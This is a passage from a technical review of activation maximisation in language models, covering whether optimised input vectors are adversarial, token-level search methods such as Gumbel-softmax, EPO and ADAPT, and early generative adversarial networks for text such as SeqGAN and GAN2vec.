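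The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, even though people cannot see them. Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that when activation maximisation uses a regulariser to make the result look natural, the regulariser hides such patterns, although the network relies on them. If BERT also uses patterns in word vectors that no person would recognise, a search that stays close to words would miss them.

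Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about text in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for strings of real tokens that look like gibberish but that two language models could translate back into a given sentence. They then gave the strings to five other models and asked questions about the content, which concerned invented entities so that the models could not answer from memory. The models answered 80 per cent correctly, compared with 98 per cent for the original sentences and 54 per cent for the same words shuffled and mixed with special characters.

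So a text can be unreadable to people and still carry meaning that several models can use. But the searches began with the shuffled words of the original sentence, and the examples still contain many of them. The strings also consist of tokens that appeared in every model's training data. Neither is true of a vector that starts from random values and ends far from every word.

### What the 3 per cent leaves out

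A list of words can describe a neuron completely even when the optimised input activates it far more strongly than the best single word does. For example, a neuron might respond equally to 100 unrelated words by adding up how far the input points towards each of them, so that the list of those words describes it completely. If the word vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, the input of the same length that activates the neuron most points in their average direction, and it activates the neuron ten times as strongly as any one of the words.

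The sparsity of words in the vector space also widens the gap. A neuron that measured how far its input pointed in a random direction would reach only about 15 per cent of its maximum on its best word, because no word lies closer to that direction. Sparsity cannot explain the whole difference in BERT, but it makes a large gap normal for any neuron whose preferred direction does not match a word.

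The comparison also used words in isolation. BERT was trained on whole passages, and its later layers combine each word with its neighbours, so a suitable sentence might raise a neuron's activation far above 1.28. Baeumel and colleagues leave longer inputs to future work, so the 3 per cent figure applies only to single words, and the share that real text can reach is unknown.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raise a more general objection to treating the strongest input as an explanation. In *Don't trust your eyes*, they prove that knowing which inputs produce the highest and lowest activations is almost no help in predicting a network's response to other inputs, unless one already knows a great deal about the network. Without such knowledge, no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation.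 They also added a few units to an image classifier so that a neuron responded to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation on it produced a picture of a doughnut. Doing this to every neuron in the last layer lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

An unreadable result is also only weak evidence that no readable input exists. *Sentence Representation with Language Models*, by the same writer as the GPT-2 and Llama experiments, describes a search with a known right answer. The search used gradient descent to find input vectors that reproduced the output of GPT-2's first layer for an ordinary sentence, so the sentence itself would have matched perfectly. In an untrained model, the search often recovered a sentence such as "The sky is blue." In the trained model, it found vectors that translated into strings like "srfAttach" and "Marketable", even though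 their output was closer to the target than the output of a slightly disturbed copy of the sentence.

### The case that the vectors are adversarial

The opposing view is that the optimised vectors are like the noise that a classifier labels "bell pepper". During training, BERT receives only the vectors of real tokens. As *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) points out, a model trained this way never learns about the space between them, so its behaviour there may be irregular. Training does not penalise a very large activation at a point that no text can produce. An unconstrained search of 5,000 steps will tend to find such points, and they may have nothing to do with how the neuron behaves on real text.

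Baeumel and colleagues concede that this may be what happened. They write that their inputs could be so unlike words because they are adversarial, and that in 768 dimensions the search may have stopped at peaks in a region that nobody can interpret. They cite *Feature Visualization*, which reports that optimising images without constraints leads to adversarial examples. It also describes a trade-off in choosing a regulariser: weak constraints avoid misleading associations but produce results less connected to real use, and strong ones do the reverse. Baeumel and colleagues recommend developing regularisers that pull the search towards the region where words lie, and in their first trials these did bring the results closer to words. Closeness alone would not rule out an adversarial input, though, since Khashabi and colleagues could train a soft prompt to lie close to almost any text they chose.

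Some evidence from language models favours the adversarial view. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared three kinds of prompt for eliciting facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. People wrote the first kind, a search algorithm assembled the second from real tokens, and gradient descent trained the third as five free vectors. In OPT-1.3b, an open model from Meta, the free vectors produced the right answer 58 per cent of the time, the assembled tokens 46 per cent and the human prompts 29 per cent.

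Kervadec and colleagues then measured which of the model's internal units each prompt activated, and scored the overlap between prompts from 0 to 100. Across the two OPT models they tested, prompts of the same kind overlapped by 33 to 66, and prompts of different kinds by only 13 to 26. The free vectors, which gave better answers, therefore activated largely different units from ordinary language. The overlap between kinds tended to be higher in the larger model, so the separation might be smaller in larger models.

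A more recent experiment suggests that the separation depends on how the vectors are trained. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes four vectors trained to make Google's Gemma 3 4B answer concisely. The test used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a model's ordinary inner vectors from a limited set of features and so rebuild unfamiliar vectors poorly. In the middle of the network, the error for the trained vectors was about 50 times that for random tokens. When the same kind of vectors were trained inside phrases such as "Be ___." and "You should ___.", the error fell towards the normal level, and the effect on the model's answers was at least as strong. The difference was much smaller for vectors that made the model answer in Spanish.

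In both experiments the researchers trained vectors to change a model's answers, whereas Baeumel and colleagues trained theirs to activate one neuron. A single neuron is probably easier to exploit, because the rest of the network can do anything while that activation rises. The activation values alone are not enough to confirm this inference.

### An experiment that could decide

The two views can be tested on real text. If an optimised vector accurately represents what a neuron responds to, it should help predict which sentences activate that neuron. If it is merely adversarial, it should help no more than a vector optimised for another neuron.

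In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures that strongly activated some part of an image classifier, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it. People chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with pictures made by activation maximisation and 92 per cent with ordinary photographs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The optimised pictures were informative, but less so than photographs found by a simple search through existing ones. The optimised pictures were also regularised, so the experiment did not test unconstrained activation maximisation.

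People cannot judge a word vector by looking at it, so a text version would need a calculation instead. One could run an optimised vector through BERT and record the activations it causes in the layers before the target neuron, then do the same for two unseen sentences, only one of which activates the neuron strongly. The sentence whose earlier activations were more similar to the vector's would be the predicted activator. Real sentences known to activate the neuron would serve as the baseline to beat, and vectors optimised for other neurons would give the chance level. A crude version of this test has already had a negative result, since the word closest to an optimised vector almost never activates the neuron most. But that result may be due to the nearest-word projection, which discards most of the vector.

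This design borrows from Geirhos and colleagues, who tested whether an optimised picture of something, such as a cat, activates the same units in an image network as photographs of cats do. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the picture's activations were no more similar to those of cat photographs than the activations of unrelated photographs were. The pictures were regularised and people could recognise them, so vectors that are unrecognisable seem unlikely to do better.

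A second experiment would show whether a vector exploits something any model learns from language or a quirk of one particular BERT. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated these two cases for images by training four more copies of a classifier from different random starts. An adversarial alteration that also affected the copies probably used real patterns in the data, and they called it an adversarial bug if it affected only the original. Very small alterations were often bugs, while larger ones mostly used real patterns. When they deliberately made alterations that did not affect the copies, random flips, crops and colour changes restored the correct label in about 86 per cent of cases.

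For BERT, one would keep the embedding table fixed, so that an input vector means the same thing in every copy, and retrain the layers above it from several random starts. Neurons may be ordered differently in each copy, so one would have to match each neuron with the neuron in every other copy that responds most similarly to ordinary text. If a vector optimised for one neuron also strongly activated its matches, that would support the faithful reading. Trabucco and colleagues' trained vectors lost much of their effect when moved between models, which is evidence against that reading, but those models differed in far more than their random starts.

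The prediction test matters more, because a vector could carry over to every copy of BERT and still be useless for explaining how the model processes a sentence. It is also much easier to run, because it needs no retraining and Baeumel and colleagues have published their code and optimised vectors.

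## Activation maximisation held to real words

Researchers can also force the search to end on real tokens. The result is text that a person can read and the model can process as ordinary input. It usually activates the neuron less than the best off-vocabulary vector would, because real tokens occupy only a few points in the space. One approach starts with mixtures of tokens and gradually narrows each mixture to a single token. Others penalise distance from the nearest token, or allow moves only from one token to another.

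Corpus search is an alternative to all of these methods and needs no gradients. A researcher runs a large collection of text through the model, records the neuron's activation, and keeps the passages with the highest values. Poerner and colleagues gave two reasons not to rely on corpus search alone. A corpus contains little ungrammatical text, so a neuron that ignores grammar can appear to respond to well-formed phrases. A neuron may also respond to two subjects that rarely occur together, such as food and sport, and the top passages may then show only one of them.

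### Mixing tokens and cooling the mixture

Poerner and colleagues compared four ways of running the search. The simplest adjusts the word vectors in E directly and projects each one to its nearest word at the end. Another adjusts the token weights in X, with E = XM as before. Without limits, those weights can become very large or negative, unlike the one-hot vectors the model saw in training. A third method prevents this with the softmax function, which turns any list of scores x into positive weights that add up to 1:

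p_v = exp(x_v) / (sum of exp(x_u) over all tokens u)

The input is now a true mixture, but nothing pushes it towards a single token. The best mixture may spread its weight over hundreds of words, and the word with the most weight may have little effect when used alone.

The fourth method adds that push. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, developed it independently. It builds on a way of drawing a random token. For each token v, draw a number U_v evenly between 0 and 1 and compute the noise g_v = −log(−log U_v). The token with the largest value of log p_v + g_v is then token v with probability exactly p_v. Picking the largest value is the only step that blocks the gradient, so Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a softmax at temperature τ:

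y_v = exp((log p_v + g_v) / τ) / (sum of exp((log p_u + g_u) / τ) over all tokens u)

Suppose the words "green", "red", "cat" and "the" in the toy vocabulary have weights p of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the noise values are 0.2, 1.1, 0.5 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the logarithms of the weights gives −0.49, −0.10, −1.80 and −2.60. "Red" has the highest total, so it is drawn even though "green" has the larger weight.

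| Temperature | green | red | cat | the | Input vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.19 | (0.53, 1.21) |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.04 | (1.05, 1.49) |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.00 | (1.24, 1.66) |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | (1.02, 1.98) |

The input is close to an average of the whole vocabulary at temperature 5, and almost exactly the vector for "red", (1, 2), at 0.1. The temperature does not change which token has the largest weight in a given draw. Over many draws with fresh noise, "red" has the largest weight 30 per cent of the time at any temperature, as Maddison and colleagues prove.

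A search that started at a low temperature would have trouble learning. The weight y_v changes with its own score at a rate of y_v(1 − y_v)/τ, where τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, this rate is 2.5 when two tokens tie with weights of 0.5, but only about 0.01 for a token with a weight of 0.001. Most draws therefore give almost no gradient, and an occasional near-tie gives a very large one. Jang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which low temperatures give nearly one-hot samples but erratic gradients, while high temperatures give samples further from one-hot but steadier gradients. They start at a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero. One of their schedules lowered it exponentially from 1 and stopped at 0.5.

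Jang and colleagues also describe a "straight-through" version, which gives the model a real one-hot choice but computes the gradient as if the model had received the mixture y. The model therefore never processes an off-vocabulary point, though the gradient belongs to a different input. On images of handwritten digits, this version did somewhat worse than the ordinary one. Those tests used choices among at most ten options, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

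### Four methods against a corpus

Poerner and colleagues tested the four methods on Imaginet, a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. It contains two networks that share word vectors. One is a language model that predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the scene in the caption. The team chose 160 neurons at random from each network's output layer, which they call the projection layer. In the hidden layers they used groups of neurons, because almost any search can drive a single hidden neuron to its maximum.

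After each search, they converted the result into real words and measured how strongly those words activated the target. This is a stricter test than measuring the activation from the optimised vectors, because it accounts for any activation lost in the conversion. Gumbel-softmax beat corpus search in both networks and both kinds of layer, by margins far too large to be due to chance. None of the other three methods beat corpus search in any network or layer type.

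| Target neuron | Best phrase in the corpus | Phrase from Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Visual neuron 315 | "pizza a sandwich and appetizers" (48.4) | "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" (64.5) |
| Predicts "umbrella" | "a woman sitting under an" (13.3) | "campbell lawn raincoat under an" (17.5) |
| Predicts "race" | "finish line at a horse" (9.5) | "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (13.3) |

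(The numbers are activations, and the spelling mistakes come from Imaginet's vocabulary.)

The optimised phrases also corrected misleading impressions from the corpus. The corpus phrase for "race" mentioned only horses, but the optimised one added motorcycles. Optimised phrases for the visual network rarely contained words such as "a" and "and". This suggests that the network ignores these words and that they appear in the top captions only because captions are grammatical. The optimised phrase for "umbrella" kept "under an" just before the predicted word, so the language model does seem to use some syntax.

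In the seven examples Poerner and colleagues print, the optimised phrase activated the neuron 16 to 43 per cent more strongly than the corpus phrase. They assume that a phrase that activates a neuron more strongly represents it better, but do not test whether the phrases help anyone predict the neuron's behaviour.

### Why the method failed on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler applied Gumbel-softmax to BERT with much less success. They started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, and kept BERT's start and end markers fixed. In one successful run the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, although the sentence soon became gibberish. Other runs never got back to their starting activation, even though a search that can change any word should at least match the sentence it started from. Changing a single word worked more often than changing a whole sentence,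 but still not reliably. When the search could also change the markers, it failed completely.

Their first explanation is that cooling can discard the best token. In one single-word search, they tried every token in the vocabulary at that position and found that "hands" activated the neuron most. But the search had given "hands" a very low weight early, and by the end it could choose only among the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much.

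The softmax formula shows why a discarded token has trouble returning. Let q be the gradient of the activation with respect to the input vector, and let s_v = q · m_v, where m_v is the word vector of token v. This number estimates how much token v would help. For a mixture y at temperature τ, the gradient for the token's score is

(y_v / τ) × (s_v − average of s over the mixture)

Because the weight y_v multiplies everything else, a token with a weight of 0.0001 receives only a five-thousandth of the push given to an equally helpful token with a weight of 0.5. A token that helps little in an early mixture can therefore lose its weight before the search tests how well it would do alone. Bäuerle and Wexler describe their mixture as a softmax of the scores divided by the temperature, without mentioning noise. If they left it out, there were also no random draws that might have brought "hands"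 back.

Their second explanation is that a token's neighbours in the embedding space can affect a neuron differently from the token itself. In another sentence, the word "for" activated a neuron strongly, but none of the words closest to it would have been among the thirty most activating. Gradient ascent relies on nearby points having similar effects. If a neuron responds to one token but not to the tokens around it, the gradient elsewhere does not lead towards that token.

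Bäuerle and Wexler then tried the same method on an easier goal. They ran a sentence through BERT, recorded the activations of a whole layer, and searched for an input that reproduced them, starting from a random sentence of the same length. This worked comparatively well, especially for early layers. In later layers, commas and words such as "for" and "and" were often replaced by something unrelated. "Duties", "include" and "sites" sometimes became "interests", "reflect" and "venues".

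The reconstruction probably succeeded because it targeted a whole layer rather than a single neuron. A neuron provides only one number, which may hardly change until the right token appears. A layer provides hundreds of numbers at every position, so each correct word brings the reconstruction closer to the target even if the others are still wrong. Some sequence of real tokens is also certain to match the target. Restricting the search to real words may also have helped, since a similar search on GPT-2 without that constraint produced gibberish.

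In another test, they shifted the recorded activation of a pronoun towards the opposite gender before reconstructing the sentence. In one case, "her" elsewhere in the sentence became "his", although they had changed only the other pronoun's activation. They describe the results of all their experiments as neither fully reproducible nor predictable, so this example is weak evidence about how BERT handles gender.

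### Penalising distance from the nearest token

Rumbelow and Watkins still let the word vectors move freely, but added a term that pulls them towards the vectors of real vocabulary entries. Their "prompt generation" looks for an input that makes a GPT model continue with a chosen token, such as " girl". The target is an output of the model instead of a neuron inside it, much like the class score in Simonyan and colleagues' work on images.

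Rumbelow described the procedure in a comment. The search starts from sensible points, such as the centres of token clusters or points near the target token. Gradient descent then adjusts the vectors to make the target more probable, while holding their length at 1 and penalising their distance from the nearest token. Rumbelow reported that fixing the length improved the results. The same method works for longer outputs by averaging over the target tokens, but it is much slower.

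A simple objective of this kind is

log P(target) − λ × (sum over positions of the squared distance to the nearest token)

Its weakness is that the penalty creates a barrier between any two tokens. If they lie a distance D apart, the penalty on the straight path between them rises to λD²/4 at the midpoint and then falls. The search crosses only if the gain in log P(target) on the way to the midpoint outweighs this penalty. The vectors drift away from the vocabulary if λ is small and stay at the tokens they started near if it is large, so the choice of starting points is unusually important.

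A vector close to a token also may not have the same effect on the model as the token itself. Khashabi and colleagues found soft prompts that worked well even though they projected to irrelevant text. The final tokens therefore have to be run through the model to confirm that they produce the target. Rumbelow and Watkins give examples of optimised prompts but do not score their method against corpus search, so its performance relative to the other approaches is unknown.

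### Swapping one token for another

If the search only moves between tokens, every input it tries is already text and needs no projection. But a 12-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 600,000 single-token swaps, and running the model on each of them would be far too slow.

The gradient can narrow the choice. With q and m as before, replacing token a with token b at one position changes the activation by roughly

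q · (m_b − m_a)

One backward pass through the model gives q for every position, and multiplying q by the embedding table estimates the gain from every possible swap. Suppose the toy prompt contains "green" and q is (−0.2, 0.5). The estimated gain is 0.7 for "red", 0.8 for "cat" and 0.05 for "the". But a gradient is only accurate for small steps, and "cat" is 4 units from "green", while "red" is 1.4 units away. The method therefore uses the estimates only to find promising swaps, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps whichever works best.

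Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, used such swaps in a method they call Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). They chose this approach partly because projecting an optimised vector to its nearest token can give a low activation. Maximising the activation alone produces gibberish, so they also reward fluency. For a prompt t, the search maximises

f(t) − λ × (average cross-entropy of t)

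where f(t) is the activation. The cross-entropy of a token is −log of the probability that a language model gave it after the preceding tokens, so predictable text has a low average. No single value of λ suits every neuron, and EPO therefore uses several at once:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens, and eight values of λ from 0.1 to 10.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient of the whole objective to list the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
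3. Make 32 copies of each prompt. In each copy, replace the token at one random position with a random token from that position's list.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each λ, keep the copy with the highest score, even if the same copy wins for several values.
5. Every 30 rounds, discard all the prompts except the best one for a randomly chosen λ, and continue from there.

A search takes 300 rounds, or about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. The discarding in step 5 helps the search escape from prompts that no single swap can improve. EPO reduces to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the 2023 method it extends, when it uses one prompt and λ = 0.

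### The trade-off in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Each search returns a range of prompts, from fluent text with lower activations to gibberish with higher activations. Perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy, and is typically about 40 for ordinary 12-token passages. These are four of the prompts for a neuron in layer 2.

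| Perplexity | Activation | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | −0.05 | "HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting" |
| 82 | 2.59 | "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap" |
| 549 | 4.71 | "HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In" |
| 156,520 | 6.71 | "OPLE COURT) st AdditionalAttoursshinelicense CopyrightSent" |

The prompt that activates the neuron most is not coherent language, and the most fluent one does not activate it at all. The prompt in the second row is readable and activates the neuron fairly strongly, but it still does not make it obvious what the neuron responds to.

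The results for neuron 5 in layer 10 were much clearer. In 60 searches from different random starts, almost every prompt that raised its activation above 5 contained a phrase for introducing an example. The neuron responded to "for example", "i.e." and "eg", to the Spanish "ejemplo", and to misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations such as "for EX'd example" activated it more strongly, which suggests it adds up evidence from several phrases. Many unrelated prompts also produced activations below 5, so the label "example neuron" describes only its strongest responses.

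Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts with the 64 most activating passages from 500 million tokens of The Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, which is close to normal for text of this length, EPO's prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 units higher. A corpus search would need a great deal of text to find "exmaple" and would be very unlikely to find some of the combined phrases.

However, the highest activation the searches found for this neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, depending on the random start. One cause is that the method changes one token at a time. If a word consists of two tokens, replacing only one may produce nonsense, even though replacing both would improve the prompt.

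A broader test used 50 random directions in each of seven layers. It compared EPO with a search through 100 million tokens of The Pile to see which found the input whose inner vector pointed furthest along each direction. EPO did better when there was no limit on how strange its prompts could be. When Thompson and colleagues accepted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the upper limit for ordinary text, the corpus search did slightly better. Much of EPO's advantage on these directions therefore came from text that people would not write.

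### Scores against dataset examples

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 205 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model. The features were chosen to differ in how often they respond, how many different words trigger them, and whether they respond to a single token or a whole passage. The reference point for each feature was the example from a text corpus that activated it most.

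Two variants of EPO were tried as ways to help it out of dead ends. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o reads the current prompts every 50 rounds and suggests new ones. EPO-Inpainting pauses the search every 15 rounds, keeps the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the activation along with some random others, and has a second language model rewrite the rest. Both can change several tokens at once.

| Method | Features on which it beat the best corpus example |
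|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% |
| EPO | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% |
| GCG | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o alone, shown the corpus examples | 17.3% |

These figures include only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Graham and colleagues chose this range to match human writing, and in their tests people's ratings of fluency closely followed cross-entropy. But the upper limit is generous, because Thompson and colleagues' sample of 12-token passages had an average of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1, which puts 9 almost five standard deviations above that average. The comparison is rough because the models and text lengths differ, but the generous limit may help explain why EPO did so much better here than under the limit of 6. The percentages also don't reflect the size of each win.

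The optimised prompts sometimes changed the interpretation of a feature. The corpus examples for one feature mostly mentioned recent celebrities, but EPO obtained stronger activations with famous people from the past. GPT-4o relied on a misleading automatic description of another feature and failed, while the EPO methods showed that the feature responded mostly to the number 1.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) builds its own short starting prompts by adding or inserting tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the prompts that activate the feature most. It then improves ten prompts in three separate groups. Half of the rounds use token swaps proposed from gradients, and the other half use tokens that the model predicts. Keeping the groups separate prevents slight variations of one early success from filling the whole population.

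They tested ADAPT on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 per cent of features, than EPO on 78.6 per cent, and than a gradient-free search called BEAST on 84.0 per cent. They also divided each activation by that of the best dataset example. On average, ADAPT matched or exceeded the other three methods on this measure in every layer.

The two comparisons give opposite results for the older methods. In ContextBench, EPO beat GCG on 92.4 per cent of features, whereas in Cardoso and colleagues' tests GCG beat EPO on 63.2 per cent. Differences in scoring probably explain much of this gap. ContextBench excludes prompts outside its fluency range, which removes most of GCG's output, while Cardoso and colleagues compare raw activations. They also gave GCG six independent attempts per feature and counted the best, and ran EPO for only 50 rounds,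 compared with 300 in Thompson and colleagues' work. Neither result shows that one method is better in general.

### How much the gradient and fluency help

Cardoso and colleagues also checked how well the gradient predicts which swaps will help. Among the swaps that GCG considered, improvements were spread almost evenly from the highest-ranked to the lowest-ranked tokens. The largest improvements were more common near the top, so the ranking is useful but noisy. It also placed punctuation and formatting tokens too low. These errors fit the toy example, in which the estimate had to extrapolate across the whole distance between two words.

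The starting prompt also mattered. On difficult features, starting from text the model had written did better than starting from random tokens in 62 per cent of comparisons. But random choices during the search still typically made results from the same start differ by 20 per cent of the best dataset activation. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, published in August 2026, starts from a real passage instead. The paper explains that the fluency constraint then only has to keep the text grammatical, rather than create grammar from nothing. Its goal is text that is hard to translate, so it does not show whether such a start would help with features inside a model.

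Fluency may be less important than Thompson and colleagues assumed. When Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG, stronger penalties gave lower activations. Three raters then scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples). The penalty made no noticeable difference to the ratings. Prompts with higher activations tended to receive higher ratings, and those that beat the best dataset example were usually easy to interpret even when they were not sentences. ADAPT's prompts received the highest ratings.

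However, the raters saw an explanation of each feature and its top dataset examples alongside the prompts, so they were judging whether a known pattern was recognisable, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. Readers can see what "calzone" and "pizzas" have in common without grammar, but they might need a fluent prompt to understand a feature that depends on sentence structure.

### Where corpus search keeps its advantage

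The better method also depends on how many features a researcher wants to examine. A single pass through a corpus can record the activations of thousands of features at once, whereas each optimisation handles one feature and takes a minute or more. Thompson and colleagues therefore consider optimisation more efficient for studying one or a few features. Optimisation can also search for prompts that activate several features together. Cardoso and colleagues searched for a prompt that activated both a feature for Marvel films and one for magnets, and obtained text containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark.

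Corpus examples may still give a better picture of a feature's ordinary behaviour. A prompt that combines three ways of saying "for example" shows what drives a neuron to its maximum, but ordinary text rarely contains one. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' generator had a similar weakness, since its texts were too alike to show a feature's full range. EPO and ADAPT also favour the strongest activation, so they are most useful alongside corpus search. They can find triggers that the corpus lacks and test explanations based on it.

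## Generative adversarial networks for text

Token swaps suit activation maximisation because the search improves one prompt at a time and can test each swap before accepting it. A GAN has a harder task because its generator must learn to produce many different texts, using only the discriminator's response to its output.

One reason researchers tried GANs on text was exposure bias, a mismatch between how ordinary language models are trained and how they generate text. These models learn by maximum likelihood, so training raises the probability of each real word given the real words before it. When the model generates text, it predicts each word from its own earlier words instead. These may include mistakes that never occurred in its training text, and the errors can accumulate. A GAN's generator trains on its own output, so it seemed to offer a solution.

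### Two separate faults

Yu and colleagues, citing Goodfellow, noted that the slight change indicated by the discriminator's gradient probably matches no token. For example, if the generator writes "green", whose vector in the toy vocabulary is (2, 1), the gradient might point to a small step to (1.98, 1.05), which matches no word.

If the generator has to output a token, such as "green", a small change to its weights will usually leave that token the same, so no gradient reaches the weights. The problem is in the learning signal, since every text the discriminator receives consists of real words.

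If the generator skips choosing a word and outputs the point (1.98, 1.05) directly, the gradient flows as it does for images. But the discriminator can then tell real text from generated text by checking whether each vector exactly matches a word, without learning anything about language. The generated points also still have to be converted into words.

### SeqGAN: real tokens and a reward

Yu and colleagues kept the tokens and replaced the missing gradient with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's choices according to a numerical reward. The reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a finished text is real. The generator's training then aims to raise

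average reward = sum over all texts Y of (probability that the generator writes Y) × D(Y)

A small change in the generator's weights may leave any particular text unchanged, but it always shifts the probabilities slightly, so this average has a usable gradient. For a single missing word, the gradient for token v's score in the generator's softmax is

p_v × (D_v − average D)

where p_v is the token's probability and D_v is the reward for the text with that token in place. Suppose the generator is filling the gap in "the ___ slept":

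| Token | Probability | Reward | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.030 |
| red | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.018 |
| cat | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.064 |
| the | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.016 |

The average reward is 0.26, and only "cat" has a higher one. The formula resembles the one for a cooled mixture of tokens, except that it uses D_v, the discriminator's output for real text, instead of a slope measured at an off-vocabulary point.

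However, nobody can compute D_v for every possible text, so the generator has to sample. Half of the draws produce "green", which receives a reward of 0.2. The simplest form of the method then makes "green" more likely, because any positive reward reinforces the sampled choice. Only the average over many draws favours "cat", which the generator samples one time in ten. With thousands of possible tokens and long texts, the training signal becomes very noisy.

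A further problem is that the discriminator rates only complete texts, so a single number has to cover every word. Yu and colleagues estimate the value of each word separately. After the generator has chosen word t, it finishes the text N times at random, and the value of the word is

Q_t = (1/N) × (sum of D over the N completed texts)

If three completions after "the cat" score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, then "cat" receives their average, 0.6. The last word needs no completions, so it receives the discriminator's score, D, directly.

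Before adversarial training, Yu and colleagues trained the generator as an ordinary language model, then trained the discriminator to separate the generator's output from real text. They then alternated between training the two. When they updated the generator many times for each update of the discriminator, the discriminator did not keep up with the generator's changes, and its rewards became misleading.

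SeqGAN's main test used a network with random weights as an artificial source of "language", which made it possible to compute the exact probability of any sequence. The average negative log-probability of the generated sequences, where lower is better, was 10.31 for random tokens, 9.04 for a model trained by maximum likelihood and 8.74 for SeqGAN. In another test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged 60 poems. They took SeqGAN's poems for human work 54 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the maximum-likelihood model's poems and 60 per cent for real ones.

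### Mixtures in place of tokens

In *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language*, Rajeswar, Subramanian and colleagues (2017) trained a generator without choosing tokens during training. The generator outputs a softmax distribution over the vocabulary at each position. The discriminator receives these distributions directly and receives real text as one-hot vectors. After training, the generated text consists of the most probable token at each position.

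The discriminator could use this difference in form. The largest entry in a vector from real text is always 1, whereas in a mixture such as (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) it is 0.6. A discriminator that checks only this entry separates real from generated text perfectly, even if the generated text is flawless English. In an ordinary GAN, a perfect discriminator leaves the generator almost no gradient. Training the generator to raise log D avoids this but can make the gradient unstable.

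Rajeswar and colleagues acknowledged the risk and relied on a different loss, based on the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that one would have to move the generated points to make their distribution match the real one. The discriminator now returns an unrestricted score, and its training maximises

average score of real texts − average score of generated texts

on the condition that the score never changes faster than the input does. One way to impose the condition is a gradient penalty, which adds (‖gradient of D‖ − 1)² to the discriminator's loss.

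With this limit, the discriminator's scores for two inputs can differ by no more than the distance between them. The vector (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) lies 0.57 from the one-hot vector (1, 0, 0, 0), so their scores can differ by at most 0.57. For (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), the maximum difference is only 0.14. The generator can therefore reduce its disadvantage gradually by sharpening its mixtures, so training on the difference in form moves its outputs towards real tokens.

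Rajeswar and colleagues tested several losses on sentences from a small artificial grammar, with 36 tokens for sentences of length 5 and 45 for length 11. They generated 1,280 sentences from each model and checked how many obeyed the grammar:

| Loss | Valid at length 5 | Valid at length 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 99.1% | 0% |
| Ordinary GAN with gradient penalty | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Wasserstein, limited weights | 94.0% | 98.0% |
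| Wasserstein with gradient penalty | 99.2% | 96.3% |

The second row suggests that limiting the discriminator's slope matters more than the Wasserstein loss, although that generator also had an extra connection between successive outputs. In the same paper, the approach worked on images of handwritten digits, where the real pixels were strictly black or white but the generator could produce greys. A mismatch in form therefore doesn't by itself make the method fail, but a grey pixel is much easier to interpret than a mixture of words.

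Real English was harder to generate. After training on news text with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the model produced "Everyone shares that Miller seems converted President as Democrat" and "It is a wrap for the annually of Morocco".

### GAN2vec: generating word vectors

Budhkar, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries*, removed the vocabulary from the generator altogether. Their method, GAN2vec, treats a sentence as a stack of word vectors, much as an image GAN treats a picture as a grid of pixels:

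1. Train word2vec on the corpus to give each word a vector of 64 numbers.
2. Convert every real sentence into a stack of these vectors.
3. Train the discriminator briefly on real stacks.
4. Feed 100 random numbers to the generator, which outputs a stack of vectors.
5. Give the discriminator real and generated stacks, then update both networks by ordinary gradients. Repeat steps 4 and 5.
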